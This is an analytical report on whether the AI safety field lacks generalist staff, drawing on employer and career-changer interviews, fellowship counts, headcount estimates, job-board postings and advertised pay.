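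A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Only 2% named MATS, which was still new. According to Asya, 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team was funding, which is a narrower description of the result than 80,000 Hours gives.

The large share for university groups fits the network explanation. A 45-year-old hospital administrator can read the 80,000 Hours website, but is unlikely to join a student reading group and make friends who later run organisations. But the percentage partly reflects whom the funder asked, and including promising young people would raise it. The published results also don't separate researchers from generalists, so they can't show whether the two groups came in by different routes.

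### What the 2018 episode implies

In 2020, only two years after the article, employers reported that hiring had become easier and that they could more easily hire people from outside the movement. This gives some support to the view that the present shortage will correct itself. It is also some evidence against a strong version of the cultural explanation. If employers' early attitudes had fixed their view of who could do these jobs, they shouldn't have become more open to outsiders so quickly.

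Low status might still have kept people out of operations. The article described operations as difficult, important work, and readers respected the advice of the organisation that published it, so it may have raised the job's status. 80,000 Hours later stopped listing operations as a separate priority path, partly because it already recommended working at effective altruism organisations in general. If low status had been keeping people away, interest might fade once the praise stopped. The episode can't show whether status mattered, because funding grew at about the same time and would have made operations staff scarcer even if attitudes had stayed the same.

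The shortage came back, which suggests that growth alone won't solve it. Growth brings in applicants, but it also creates organisations that need experienced managers straight away. Someone who started a junior operations job in 2018 had at most four years' experience in 2022, when employers were looking for chiefs of staff. By 2026 that person could have eight, enough for many of the senior posts that employers now say they can't fill.

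It would therefore help to find out what happened to the people these organisations hired between 2018 and 2020. If most left, the field may have lost many of the senior generalists it now wants, and training more beginners would do little good until organisations got better at keeping staff. If most stayed and now hold senior roles, the first campaign worked, but the field has since grown to need more generalists than it supplied.

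## Interviews with employers and career changers

Interviewers can ask leaders what went wrong the last time they tried to hire operations staff, as well as whether they want more. Two groups have asked AI safety employers such questions since 2024: a pair of career changers who wanted generalist jobs themselves, and MATS, which trains researchers and employs generalists to run its programmes.

### A first round with employers

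Uladzislau Linnik had run operations and finance for small architecture and IT firms, and Enisa Ismaili had led technology teams. Both were moving into AI safety at their own expense. Linnik had applied to four training programmes for generalists and got into one. They suspected that the field needed fellowships for particular generalist jobs, such as operations in AI governance, and wanted to find out whether employers also saw a gap. They acknowledged that they had good reason to find one. According to a forum profile, Ismaili is now co-launching GenerAISts, a project to map the gap and design a way to close it.

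In 2026 Linnik and Ismaili approached about 20 organisations and got replies from twelve. They completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer, so the findings rest on about seven people. These were senior staff who ran operations, finance or hiring, mostly at organisations that do fieldbuilding or governance. An AI system first sorted the transcripts by theme, and Linnik and Ismaili then checked every label by hand. The organisations that never replied may have had no complaints, or may have been too short of staff to answer.

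Four participants said they usually hired generalists through a personal connection, and all but one of the others implied it. The connection might be a departing colleague's recommendation or a conversation at a conference. Some had tried open hiring rounds, but got few applicants or applicants who didn't know the field.

In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, the fieldbuilding blogger gergo (2025) thought employers might fill 30% to 50% of the movement's paid jobs without an ordinary open hiring round. Conor Barnes of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that the figure was probably above 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Barnes sees unusually many advertised jobs, but unadvertised ones never reach his board, so his estimate is only an informed guess.

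Not every participant felt a shortage. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring generalists was not among its main problems, and that a referral had resolved its latest difficulty in operations. There were only seven or so participants, so even one such leader is a sizeable minority. However, someone who matches candidates to jobs said that about half the posts they filled in a year were close to operations work, which suggests steady demand across many employers.

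Employers also disagreed about whom to look for. Some put commitment first, because a new hire can learn about the field at work but an employer can't easily make someone care about it. Others put professional skill first and argued that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects has already shown commitment. An applicant could therefore impress one organisation and be rejected immediately by another for the same kind of job, without learning why. The participant with the most hiring experience preferred people who had worked in other non-profits and were used to grant cycles and legal compliance. Whatever they thought about commitment, employers relied mainly on work tests when they hired for operations.

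The participants also mentioned, unprompted, that the field's staff are young and have similar backgrounds. They thought that keen beginners were probably plentiful, but that people who had spent years managing staff, dealing with governments or running a business were scarce. One participant said colleagues in AI safety were far younger on average than in any other sector they had worked in. Another had started teaching colleagues ordinary professional practices, such as managing people and writing standard procedures, and met a good deal of friction. At one organisation, people without an operations background had made operational decisions the way researchers would, and someone else had to correct the results.

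### Missing procedures

One participant suggested that AI safety organisations lack procedures as well as people. Someone who had worked at a six-year-old organisation found no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to piece this together by asking a chain of former employees. Several others described problems that fit this pattern. In 2019, operations staff at effective altruism organisations had already ranked documenting routines among their most pressing problems.

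Missing procedures could cause a staff shortage by making each departure more damaging and each newcomer slower to train. They might also put off experienced administrators who expect a working payroll system and some idea of what counts as success. One participant, who was used to judging work by revenue and product performance, found no equivalent measures and had to help build them. A staff shortage could also cause the lack of procedures, because an organisation without a capable operations manager has nobody to write them. Linnik and Ismaili suspect that each problem makes the other worse. If so, new hires need time to write procedures, and an employer who fills all their hours with urgent tasks will have the same problem two years later.

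They listed this among a few tentative root causes and said the evidence for all of them was thin. They also suggested the cultural explanation, that hiring norms date from when the field was younger and mostly did research. One participant argued that experienced outsiders can learn about AI safety quickly but have nobody to introduce them to employers. If so, a person who could make good introductions would help these outsiders more than another introductory course.

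### Four readings of the gap

Linnik and Ismaili thought that what they heard in the interviews could fit at least four explanations for the shortage of generalists. Each explanation would predict a different pattern in hiring records.

| Account of the gap | What hiring records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| A continuous shortage across the field | Most organisations have generalist posts that stay open for months |
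| Separate problems for employers, candidates and funders | Solving one group's problem, for example by giving applicants a better credential, leaves the others' unsolved |
| Local shortages that come and go, which referrals patch | Vacancies appear when someone leaves and close quickly where the director knows many people |
| Shortages in particular jobs at particular stages of growth | Long vacancies for a few jobs, such as research manager or first head of operations, and short ones for the rest |

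They found some support for the first three and only limited evidence for the last. Yet the last would explain why a small, established organisation could have no trouble while others struggle. MATS had also heard in 2024 that organisations start to badly need managers when they reach a particular size.

They also took seriously the possibility that no intervention is needed. A hard and uncertain route into the field might select persistent, capable people effectively, and founding a project that fails may be good training for running a successful one. Long application processes do select for persistence, but they also favour people with savings, and an employer can't tell from a CV whether persistence or savings got someone through.

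### Experienced people who can't get in

Linnik and Ismaili interviewed 25 more people, many of whom they found through their first article. Eighteen were experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and seven were leaders of organisations or people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as government, law, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people said this was the most complicated career change they had ever made. However, people who had moved into AI safety easily would have had less reason to respond to an article about how hard it is. Linnik and Ismaili also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking.

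In the first round, employers had said that experienced people from outside were scarce. By the second, such people were applying in large numbers, and Linnik and Ismaili asked why so few of them got in. A commenter who ran a career bootcamp had already been surprised by the talk of scarcity, because many accomplished professionals interested in AI safety were signing up.

One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects job. Reading each for five minutes would take 56 hours. Reading each for 30 seconds, which is how long one interviewee said a CV gets, would take less than six. In 30 seconds, a reader can recognise a fellowship they have heard of, but will struggle to work out what a deputy director in a state health department does. A public health worker with over 20 years' experience, mostly in government, commented that several people had told them former government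 employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The worker replied that public health staff constantly make decisions under great uncertainty.

Employers differed about the quality of these applicants. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who seemed ready to advance, which seems inconsistent with the 0 to 5 qualified applicants that Kairos and Constellation reported. They may have been counting different things, since passing a first screen is easier than meeting every core requirement. Others complained that some CVs matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine, and one recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. At another organisation, people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background excelled. If such results are common, employers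 are right to distrust CVs and should rely on them less when deciding whom to test.

Seven of the professionals thought employers were too cautious. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in all. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, by contrast, leaders on average judged an unfilled junior job to be a bigger loss than settling for their second choice. A commenter from regulated financial and professional services said that firms there accept some bad hires as normal and worry more about empty posts. Those firms are usually much bigger than an AI safety non-profit, so they can absorb bad hires more easily.

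Long selection processes also burden applicants. Linnik and Ismaili calculate that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total. Even if only a tenth of the applications are serious, that is 200 hours, more than a month of full-time work, and nearly all of it produces nothing. Many candidates don't get useful feedback. Eight interviewees also described interviewers who were still learning how to judge the kind of work they were hiring for, and one employer tested candidates on different skills from those in its job description.

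*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to find work in the field. Marais, a freelance web designer, became worried about AI in late 2025 after watching a video about a scenario in which it advances very fast. Marais took an introductory course on effective altruism, then did unpaid work for two AI safety organisations. For one, Marais interviewed users and led the redesign of an events page, and for the other rebranded and rebuilt the whole website. Careers advisers and people at a conference in London said these skills were in demand. By June 2026, Marais had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

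People had repeatedly advised Marais to write in public to show commitment and clear thinking. Ben West, who hires generalists, replied that he doubted this advice too, and that applicants should show success at the work they want to do, though he conceded that this is hard for generalists. Another commenter argued that if demand were really so great, nobody would have to work unpaid for months. The commenter added that people should at least say the shortage is of highly skilled generalists.

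West answered that he had considered several ways to word this in an advertisement and saw a drawback in each. The word "senior" discourages talented young people, and asking for anyone who "can do X" mostly tests applicants' confidence. Asking for people who have already done X excludes able people who have done something slightly different. He could ask contacts whose judgement he trusts, but then he wouldn't hire from outside his circle. An employer in West's position can end up relying on contacts without preferring insiders.

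Marais's case is limited evidence that these organisations are closed to career changers. Six months is not long for a career change, and a four-person non-profit may need a new website only once every few years. The advisers who said that design skills were needed may have meant that the field needed them, not that any employer had the budget for them.

### Too few people to supervise

MATS has interviewed employers mainly about researchers and the people who manage them. In early 2024 its staff spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each. They sorted candidates into Iterators, who run experiments quickly; Connectors, who come up with new lines of research; and Amplifiers, who know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or at communicating. Amplifiers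 are a narrower group than generalists, since most people who could run a payroll don't know enough to be useful as researchers.

Organisations with fewer than ten staff seldom needed an Amplifier, because money was tight and the founders could usually manage. Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers more than Iterators, and the need became strong at around 20 staff. A job advertisement from the time supports this. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, wrote that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire.

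One of the MATS interviewers later explained that each additional manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more Iterators. Many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." So there can be an urgent need for managers even when the field needs far more researchers than managers. An organisation that hires only people who run experiments will soon have more of them than its managers can supervise.

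In 2024, MATS thought that many people outside the field had these management skills, and that organisations often hired them successfully even if they had little involvement in AI safety. Researchers from outside could need six months or more of further study. MATS nevertheless found that too few Amplifiers were arriving from other fields or moving up from technical jobs. Several growing organisations had looked for managers with strong ideas about research, and noticed that such people tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to look mainly for people skills and some familiarity with AI safety, because their leaders already had enough ideas.

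John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Most worked on technical AI safety. They reported that many able juniors were entering the field, but that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them. Money didn't solve this, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well.

Organisations therefore hired only people who needed very little supervision. The evidence they trusted most was their own experience of working with the candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew. They found ordinary academic references nearly useless because "every professor says their students are brilliant." Employers thus have another honest reason to rely on contacts, since an organisation with no time to correct a hiring mistake wants the most reliable evidence it can get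 beforehand. Some of the larger organisations had people who could supervise new staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

Teichman's findings complicate the claim by Kairos and Constellation that generalists are the field's biggest gap. A few months before they made that claim, technical employers had named senior researchers as a major bottleneck. Each answer probably reflects which organisations were hiring and what roles they wanted to fill. The two shortages overlap in jobs like research management, where someone without a great research record can take some work off a senior researcher. Employers in the same interviews also reported growing demand for Amplifiers to manage projects across several organisations and to turn technical work into policy.

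MATS had an interest in these results. It runs a research fellowship, concluded that fellowships are crucial to hiring, and asked for donations at the end of the report. But the main finding is more credible because it is awkward for MATS, since it implies that many of the juniors MATS trains will struggle to find a job.

### Automation and junior jobs

AI may be reducing the demand for beginners further. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had completely changed in three years, as AI agents began to build whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of these agents because they could spot badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted bad code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would want fewer juniors for technical work and more people who have good judgement, deal well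 with others, or are skilled at directing AI systems.

All of this evidence comes from software and research. If it carries over to operations, an experienced manager would notice that an AI-written employment contract breaks local law, while a beginner might send it out. Automation could also remove the safest tasks for a beginner, such as drafting a handbook, because an employer may stop hiring people for work an AI system can do in minutes. But a manager who no longer has to write the handbook would have more time to train somebody.

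Automation might also increase the supply of managers. Linnik and Ismaili suggest that as AI takes over more research, organisations could train more of their researchers to be leaders. This would help only if those researchers wanted to manage, and many don't.

Forecasts of this kind deserve caution. MATS had not formally checked its 2024 report's predictions when a commenter asked how well they had held up, though it thought its types of candidate were still useful. The people it interviewed in 2024 had disagreed about which skills the field would need later.

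### How fast an outsider can learn the field

Several employers in Linnik and Ismaili's first round thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, but that good professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The new hire learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more effective. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for a panel discussion, also gives the example of Apollo Research's people and operations manager, who came from BCG X, Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. Both examples are successes that someone chose to mention, and there is no matching list of outsiders who failed.

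A commenter who had once run AI Safety ANZ, a small fieldbuilding group, thought that learning the field so quickly would take a great deal of individual mentoring, which they doubted anyone provided. They suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. In their view, people in AI safety see the world in very different ways, and a newcomer who reduces these views to a few bullet points will wrongly think they understand them, a mistake the commenter had made themselves. They admitted they had little management experience.

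The same commenter thought that an employer who hires someone without this understanding has to limit how far that person can be promoted, which makes the relationship awkward. This limit might suit an accountant who wants to remain one, but their time in the field might later lead another organisation to hire them for a job that needs strategic judgement.

Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, made a similar point when replying to gergo, who had written that people can acquire context fairly fast. Rowlands wrote that a venture capitalist might have excellent grantmaking skills but would still need to know the weaknesses of different plans for reducing AI risk and what other funders were doing. That can take much longer than learning the main concepts.

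How much context matters probably depends on the job. gergo thought it matters less in operations and communications, and more in fieldbuilding, fundraising from the field's own donors, and management above the junior level. Linnik and Ismaili's participants disagreed most clearly about research managers. One said a strong project manager without some research background would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more. The former product manager who managed research at MATS in London found that a deep technical grasp of a project wasn't always necessary, which gives the second view a little support.

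Some of the disagreement may come from counting different things. If a new head of operations talks to the director for five hours a week, six weeks of this takes 30 hours of the director's time. An employer might remember it as six weeks of learning, while a sceptic would call it heavy mentoring. It could still be better than leaving the post empty, but directors who already supervise too many people may not have 30 hours to spare. Learning also takes longer where nobody has written anything down, because the newcomer has to get every answer from a busy colleague.

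Employers could test both views. If experienced outsiders can learn what they need within weeks, they should need frequent correction at first, but by the third month hardly more than insiders in the same job. Insiders with little professional experience should keep making ordinary management mistakes for much longer. If outsiders need heavy mentoring, those who get it should do clearly better than those who don't. After a year, those left to learn alone should still misjudge strategic questions, such as which applicants to admit to a fellowship, even if they run it smoothly.

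### Low context and low commitment

A communications worker who joined the discussion of Marais's account used their own job, outside AI safety, to explain the difference between context and commitment. They had plenty of context, since they understood their employer's product, why it was being built and who was involved. But they had little commitment, as they didn't think much of the product and would probably leave for a better offer.

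It matters whether a candidate lacks context or commitment, because only context comes with time at work. Someone who doesn't know the field's organisations in January may know them well by June, but if they don't care about AI risk, they may still approve the wrong projects or leave. An employer who mistakes a lack of context for a lack of commitment will reject people who would soon have learned what they needed to know.

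Employers fairly often seem to mistake familiarity with the community for commitment. In Linnik and Ismaili's second round of interviews, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity, such as whether an applicant had attended the community's events or knew its vocabulary. Nine of the candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. gergo's advice for applicants lists dozens of terms, books and people that an insider would recognise. A determined applicant could memorise much of this without believing any of it, so knowing it is poor evidence of commitment.

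David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety group, told gergo that he cared whether applicants took AI risk seriously and could grasp the core ideas. He didn't mind whether they knew the phrase "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it). Kristoffersson thought he might be unusual in this, because he had tried not to hire only insiders.

Linnik and Ismaili warn employers against confusing context with commitment, but they confuse the two themselves when they set out what each side predicts. They write that employers who put commitment first expect people with little context to make poor decisions about the mission. Yet those employers had said that new hires can learn context on the job, so they should instead expect poor decisions from people who lack commitment, however much context those people have.

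Willingness to accept low pay has become a less reliable sign of an applicant's commitment. Interviewees in the second round pointed out that recent job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies had left many experienced people looking for meaningful work. Someone who has lost their job may accept a low salary without caring much about AI, so employers need another way to judge commitment. They could ask applicants to explain, in their own words, which AI risks worry them and what evidence would change their minds.

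### Agreement among small samples

Linnik and Ismaili's participants and Teichman's interviewees agree that employers trust a personal recommendation more than almost anything in an application. Employers in Linnik and Ismaili's first round and in both sets of MATS interviews wanted more people who could manage or supervise others. Very cautious hiring came up in Linnik and Ismaili's second round and in the MATS interviews of late 2025. The idea that missing procedures cause the shortage has much less support, since only one participant suggested it directly.

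These findings are not fully independent, because the people who study the subject read and comment on one another's work. For example, Ryan Kidd guided the later MATS study, and Kidd, Linnik and Ismaili all gave feedback on the April 2026 review of published material about hiring. Linnik and Ismaili spoke mainly to fieldbuilding and governance organisations in their first round, while MATS spoke mostly to technical organisations, and mostly about researchers. The interviews therefore include little about how technical organisations hire for finance, events or recruitment.

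None of the interviewers reported records of what became of rejected candidates, so their studies can't show whether employers turned away people who would have done well. An employer could get part of the answer by looking up its rejected finalists a year later. If several of them were running programmes well at similar organisations, its standards were probably too strict or it was testing the wrong things. It would learn less about finalists who had left the field, and there may be many. Of the 18 professionals in the second round, seven said they could no longer justify the effort of trying to get in.

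## Counts of training places, vacancies and staff

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation forecast that there would be 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows that year and around 300 other fellows. They based this on a count of about 20 research fellowships and about seven for everyone else. They also estimated that the programmes for fieldbuilders, mainly Pathfinder and a few places at the Astra Fellowship, led to only 5 to 10 fieldbuilding hires a year.

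The gap is large, but it could reflect the mix of jobs, since a field that employs ten researchers for every generalist should train more researchers. To judge whether the field neglects generalists, we also need the number of jobs and vacancies for each group, and those figures are much rougher.

### What counts as a fellowship

Eight months earlier, Chris Clay had counted over 20 full-time training programmes, only three of them for non-researchers. Each of the three accepted at most 2% of applicants, while research fellowships accepted under 5%. Uladzislau Linnik looked for programmes he could join himself and found about six, not counting incubators for founders.

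Some of the rise from three to seven is probably real, since new programmes opened in between. But the counts also use different definitions. Clay included only full-time programmes, whereas Kairos and Constellation probably included part-time ones, which could change the total substantially. According to the job advertisement *Founding Generalist*, Kairos trained over 600 people in one year through its main programmes, including SPAR, which it calls the largest AI safety research fellowship. SPAR could therefore supply up to a quarter of all research fellows. A student who spends a few hours a week on a SPAR project gets much less training than someone who spends three months at MATS, and anyone who does both is counted twice.

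It is also unclear how Kairos and Constellation counted policy programmes. The April 2026 review of published material on hiring found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance alone, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year. If Kairos and Constellation counted all of these as research, at most five of their 20 research fellowships could be technical, which can't be right. If they left some out, the total number of places is higher than they said. Many policy fellows also go on to jobs that involve little research, such as advising a legislator, so it isn't obvious whether their fellowships should count as research.

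Clay's acceptance rates suggest that people want non-research places at least as much as research places. An acceptance rate of 2% means 50 applications per place, and a rate of 5% means 20. But Clay's data cover only three non-research programmes, and a short application form can halve an acceptance rate without attracting any additional serious candidates.

Funding more places might not produce more fellows, either. The April 2026 review reports, from unpublished research, that many research fellowships and at least a few policy ones accept fewer people than they have room for. If non-research programmes do the same, their intake is limited by how many applicants they consider good enough.

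### Places for each existing job

In the same announcement, Kairos and Constellation wrote that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, while a few thousand do research. They were answering the objection that the field already has plenty of non-research jobs, and they didn't compare these figures with their count of fellows.

Suppose the field employs 300 generalists and 3,000 researchers. Non-research programmes would then train one person a year for each existing generalist job (300 / 300), and research programmes would train 0.75 for each research job (2,250 / 3,000, using the middle of the range). Generalists would have slightly more training places relative to their numbers. But "a few" is vague. With 500 generalists and 2,000 researchers, the figures would be 0.6 and 1.1, and researchers would have more places relative to their numbers. In both cases, the difference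 is much smaller than the seven- or eightfold gap in the number of places.

So the raw count doesn't show that anyone neglected generalists. Kairos and Constellation could still be right for other reasons, some of which they mention.

The 300 places cover very different jobs. Programmes outside research now train journalists, communicators and founders as well as fieldbuilders, and few journalism fellows will become events managers. If half of the 300 places are for work like journalism, only 150 are left for people who want to run programmes or operations, while many of the generalist jobs remain.

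Perhaps few of the fellows end up in the jobs. MATS reports that 80% of the people it trained before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a similar figure for non-research fellowships as a group. The figure of 5 to 10 fieldbuilding hires a year seems very low, but most Pathfinder fellows want to be researchers, and it's unclear how many of the others looked for a fieldbuilding job. If, say, 80% of research fellows and 20% of other fellows entered the field, research programmes would supply 0.6 new staff for each existing job and other programmes would supply 0.2.

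Demand for generalists may also be growing faster. Growth and departures both create openings, and a young organisation that reaches 20 people may need its first three managers within a year. If the number of generalist jobs starts at 300 and grows by 25% in a year, and 10% of staff leave, there are 105 openings and nearly three fellows for each. If the number grows by 70% instead, there are 240 openings and only 1.25 fellows for each, which is very few because some fellows will be unsuitable and others will change their minds.

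Kairos and Constellation also think fewer people now aim for these jobs, because some routes into them have disappeared and because people who expect advanced AI soon feel they have no time to change direction. They gave no figures, and such people would be hard to count.

### How many people work in the field

The calculation depends on there being a few thousand researchers, but the most detailed headcount of the whole field is lower than that. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on AI safety. He counted about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all.

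Most of the 500 non-technical staff are not generalists. By "non-technical" McAleese meant policy, governance and advocacy, and he classified staff by their organisation, so an accountant at a technical organisation would count as technical. Of the 489 staff on his non-technical list, 384 work at organisations he labelled "research" or "governance", such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the European AI Office. There is no category for operations or fieldbuilding. His technical list includes MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which have 48 staff between them, many of whom run programmes and offices. BlueDot Impact, Kairos and 80,000 Hours, which employ many of the field's generalists, are on neither list.

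The table shows how much the choice of headcount matters. It assumes 2,250 research places and 300 others.

| Headcount used | Research places per researcher | Other places per generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 researchers and 300 generalists, one reading of Kairos and Constellation | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| McAleese's total of 1,100, of whom 300 are generalists | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| McAleese's technical and non-technical staff, wrongly treated as researchers and generalists | 3.8 | 0.6 |

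If the field employs 300 generalists and 2,250 researchers, both groups have the same number of training places per job. If it employs many fewer researchers, they have far more places per job than generalists do, as Kairos and Constellation's argument requires.

McAleese's total is probably too low. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, commented that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed. The same researcher said that many academics work on AI safety at institutions that don't use the label, and that several Chinese groups were missing. Other mistakes inflate the total. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only about a quarter of the 25 staff listed there worked on relevant questions,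 and Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. These corrections wouldn't triple the total unless there are very many missing academics, which there might be if anyone at a university who publishes on the safety of language models counts as an AI safety researcher.

Kairos and Constellation didn't explain how they reached their figures, which seem to be the only 2026 estimate that separates researchers from other staff. Their argument would be stronger with McAleese's smaller estimate of the field. But by that estimate, research programmes train nearly three people a year for every employed researcher, so there could just as well be too many research fellowships as too few for generalists.

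McAleese also estimated that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%, while non-technical organisations grew roughly linearly. These rates are less reliable than the headcount because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. If an organisation founded in 2015 has ten staff today, he counted ten in 2015 as well. The rates therefore include new organisations but not growth inside old ones, so they would miss an old organisation hiring its first head of operations or adding a layer of managers.

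If technical staff grew by 21% a year, a field of 600 would add about 126 jobs in a year, and there would be 16 to 20 research fellows for each new job. Growth was probably faster, but even at twice that rate there would be at least eight fellows per job.

Ryan Kidd's figures for MATS suggest a similar squeeze. He wrote in November 2025 that applications to be a fellow were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications to be a mentor by 2.2, but the number of researchers deployed was growing by only 1.25. After three years at those rates, there would be nearly six times as many applicants for fellowships but only about twice as many working researchers. Kidd took this to mean that the field is short of training programmes and founders. That is plausible, since applications to mentor were growing fastest, but the numbers would look the same if most of the extra applicants and mentors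 weren't good enough. Kidd's growth rate for researchers also isn't independent support for McAleese's, because Kidd had given McAleese data on organisations.

### Advertised jobs

Vacancies are a better measure of what employers want than existing staff numbers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security jobs from the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The board tags each job with one or more of the main skills it needs, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

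| Skill | Postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 21% |
| Operations | 702 | 19% |
| Information security | 683 | 19% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Outreach | 253 | 7% |
| Legal | 44 | 1% |
| Finance | 43 | 1% |

The figure for operations is too high, because the board tagged strategy jobs as operations until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers it to about 554. Since 153 jobs required both operations and management, between 913 and 1,061 required at least one, or 300 to 350 a year.

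Employers advertised about 520 research jobs a year, fewer than two for each job in operations or management. Fellowships train seven or eight researchers for each person they train for anything else. There were therefore four or five research places for each advertised research job, and about one non-research place for each advertised job in operations or management. Comparing places with vacancies gives better evidence of neglect than counting places alone, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of the size of the field.

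This comparison has weaknesses. Research fellows can also become software engineers, and including those jobs lowers the research figure to between three and four places per job. Some management jobs involve managing research, so they may suit former research fellows. The 540 employers on the board include AI companies, governments and universities, where an operations job may not require a background in AI safety.

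Non-profits complain most about the shortage, but they advertised surprisingly few operations and management jobs. Zurek identified 440 postings from 53 non-profits over the three years. Research was the most common skill, required in 205 postings, and outreach came third with 92. Operations and management ranked lower, so each appeared in at most 92 postings, and 30 postings required both. At most 154 postings, about 50 a year, were therefore for operations or management. If most of the 300 non-research fellows want to work at non-profits, they already outnumber the advertised jobs several times over, and many of those jobs are too senior for them.

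Zurek missed some small non-profits, and the board misses jobs that employers never advertise. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that employers often say they would love to hire people with decades of experience but may not advertise those jobs. If Conor Barnes is right that over 80% of senior hires bypass open rounds, and AI safety is typical of the wider movement, each advertised senior post represents at least five senior hires. The board would then be a very poor guide to openings for heads of operations, though a fairly good one to openings for juniors.

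Zurek also looked at 349 leadership jobs, such as director or chief of staff. Just over half were tagged as needing management skills, about a third operations and only 8.6% research. Zurek, who was on Astra's fieldbuilding track at the time, concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably not the way to fill these jobs. The tags don't quite support this, because they cover only a job's main skills, and an employer who advertises for a manager can still choose a candidate who used to be a researcher. Testing Clay's idea of a research filter would require finding out who got these 349 jobs and what they had done before.

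### What a job-seeker finds

Linnik, who was applying for jobs, searched four job boards between 12 August and 17 September 2025 and found 25 generalist posts in AI safety that matched his skills. He estimated that it would take four or five months to find 100, so a year might bring about 250. *Survey results* (2025), by 80,000 Hours, reports that the organisation's own board listed over 300 AI safety jobs that September, and names chiefs of staff among the people employers find hardest to hire. Linnik's figures give an idea of how few openings an experienced outsider may see in a month. They don't measure demand, because he counted only jobs that suited him, and a chief of staff with a technical background would have drawn up a different list.

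A job board can list more jobs than there are vacancies. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists* describes a hand count of the 40 "operations" jobs on the 80,000 Hours board in 2025. Nine were general applications not tied to a specific vacancy, and eight were information security jobs. If none fell into both groups, only 23 were openings for an operations manager. Twenty-four of the 40 were in the San Francisco Bay Area.

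Zurek, by contrast, believed that the three years of data contained very few general applications. Both could be right, because a general application can stay on the board for a year while an ordinary advertisement disappears after a month. General applications therefore make up a larger share of the board on any given day than of all postings over three years.

The two counts also give a rough estimate of how long the advertisements stay up. The board added an average of 15 to 20 operations jobs a month. If 31 were open at once, excluding general applications, each stayed up for about two months (31 divided by 15 to 20 gives 1.6 to 2.1), which is a fairly ordinary time to accept applications. This doesn't measure how long employers took to hire, because an advertisement usually comes down at the deadline whether or not anyone suitable applied, and an employer who found nobody may have advertised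 the same job again.

Nobody seems to have published how long generalist posts in AI safety stay empty, or how that compares with research posts. If research posts took two months to fill and operations posts took eight, employers would be having more trouble filling operations posts, however many of each they advertised.

### Pay

Employers who can't fill a job usually have to offer more pay, so a shortage should also raise wages. Few of the operations jobs in the 2025 hand count stated their pay. One that did offered $25 to $45 an hour, or about $52,000 to $93,000 a year full-time. By some measures, anyone in the Bay Area earning under $117,000 at the time was poor.

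Other employers offered more. Kairos advertised $90,000 to $150,000 for a generalist who could work from anywhere. In the summer of 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) offered about £41,000 to £75,000 for operations generalists, normally based in London. A year later, 80,000 Hours (2026) offered headhunters in London £84,000 to £109,000.

The lowest pay for a headhunter in 2026 was higher than the highest pay for an operations generalist in 2025. Part of the difference may be due to a general rise in salaries, but employers may also value knowledge of the field's people and organisations, which a headhunter can't work without, more than the ability to run an office. If so, the shortage is of people with that knowledge, and an able administrator from outside the field has less bargaining power than talk of a generalist shortage suggests.

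Settling that would take several years of pay data for the same jobs and for research jobs, which a handful of advertisements can't provide. If non-profits have struggled to fill generalist posts since 2022 but have raised pay for them no faster than for research posts, they may lack the money to compete, or they may want generalists less than they say.

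## Grant records and the structure of funding

A non-profit can raise its operations manager's pay or take on a trainee only if a grant covers the cost. According to the funding explanation of the shortage, AI safety grants too rarely cover such costs. Its proponents attribute this to several different causes.

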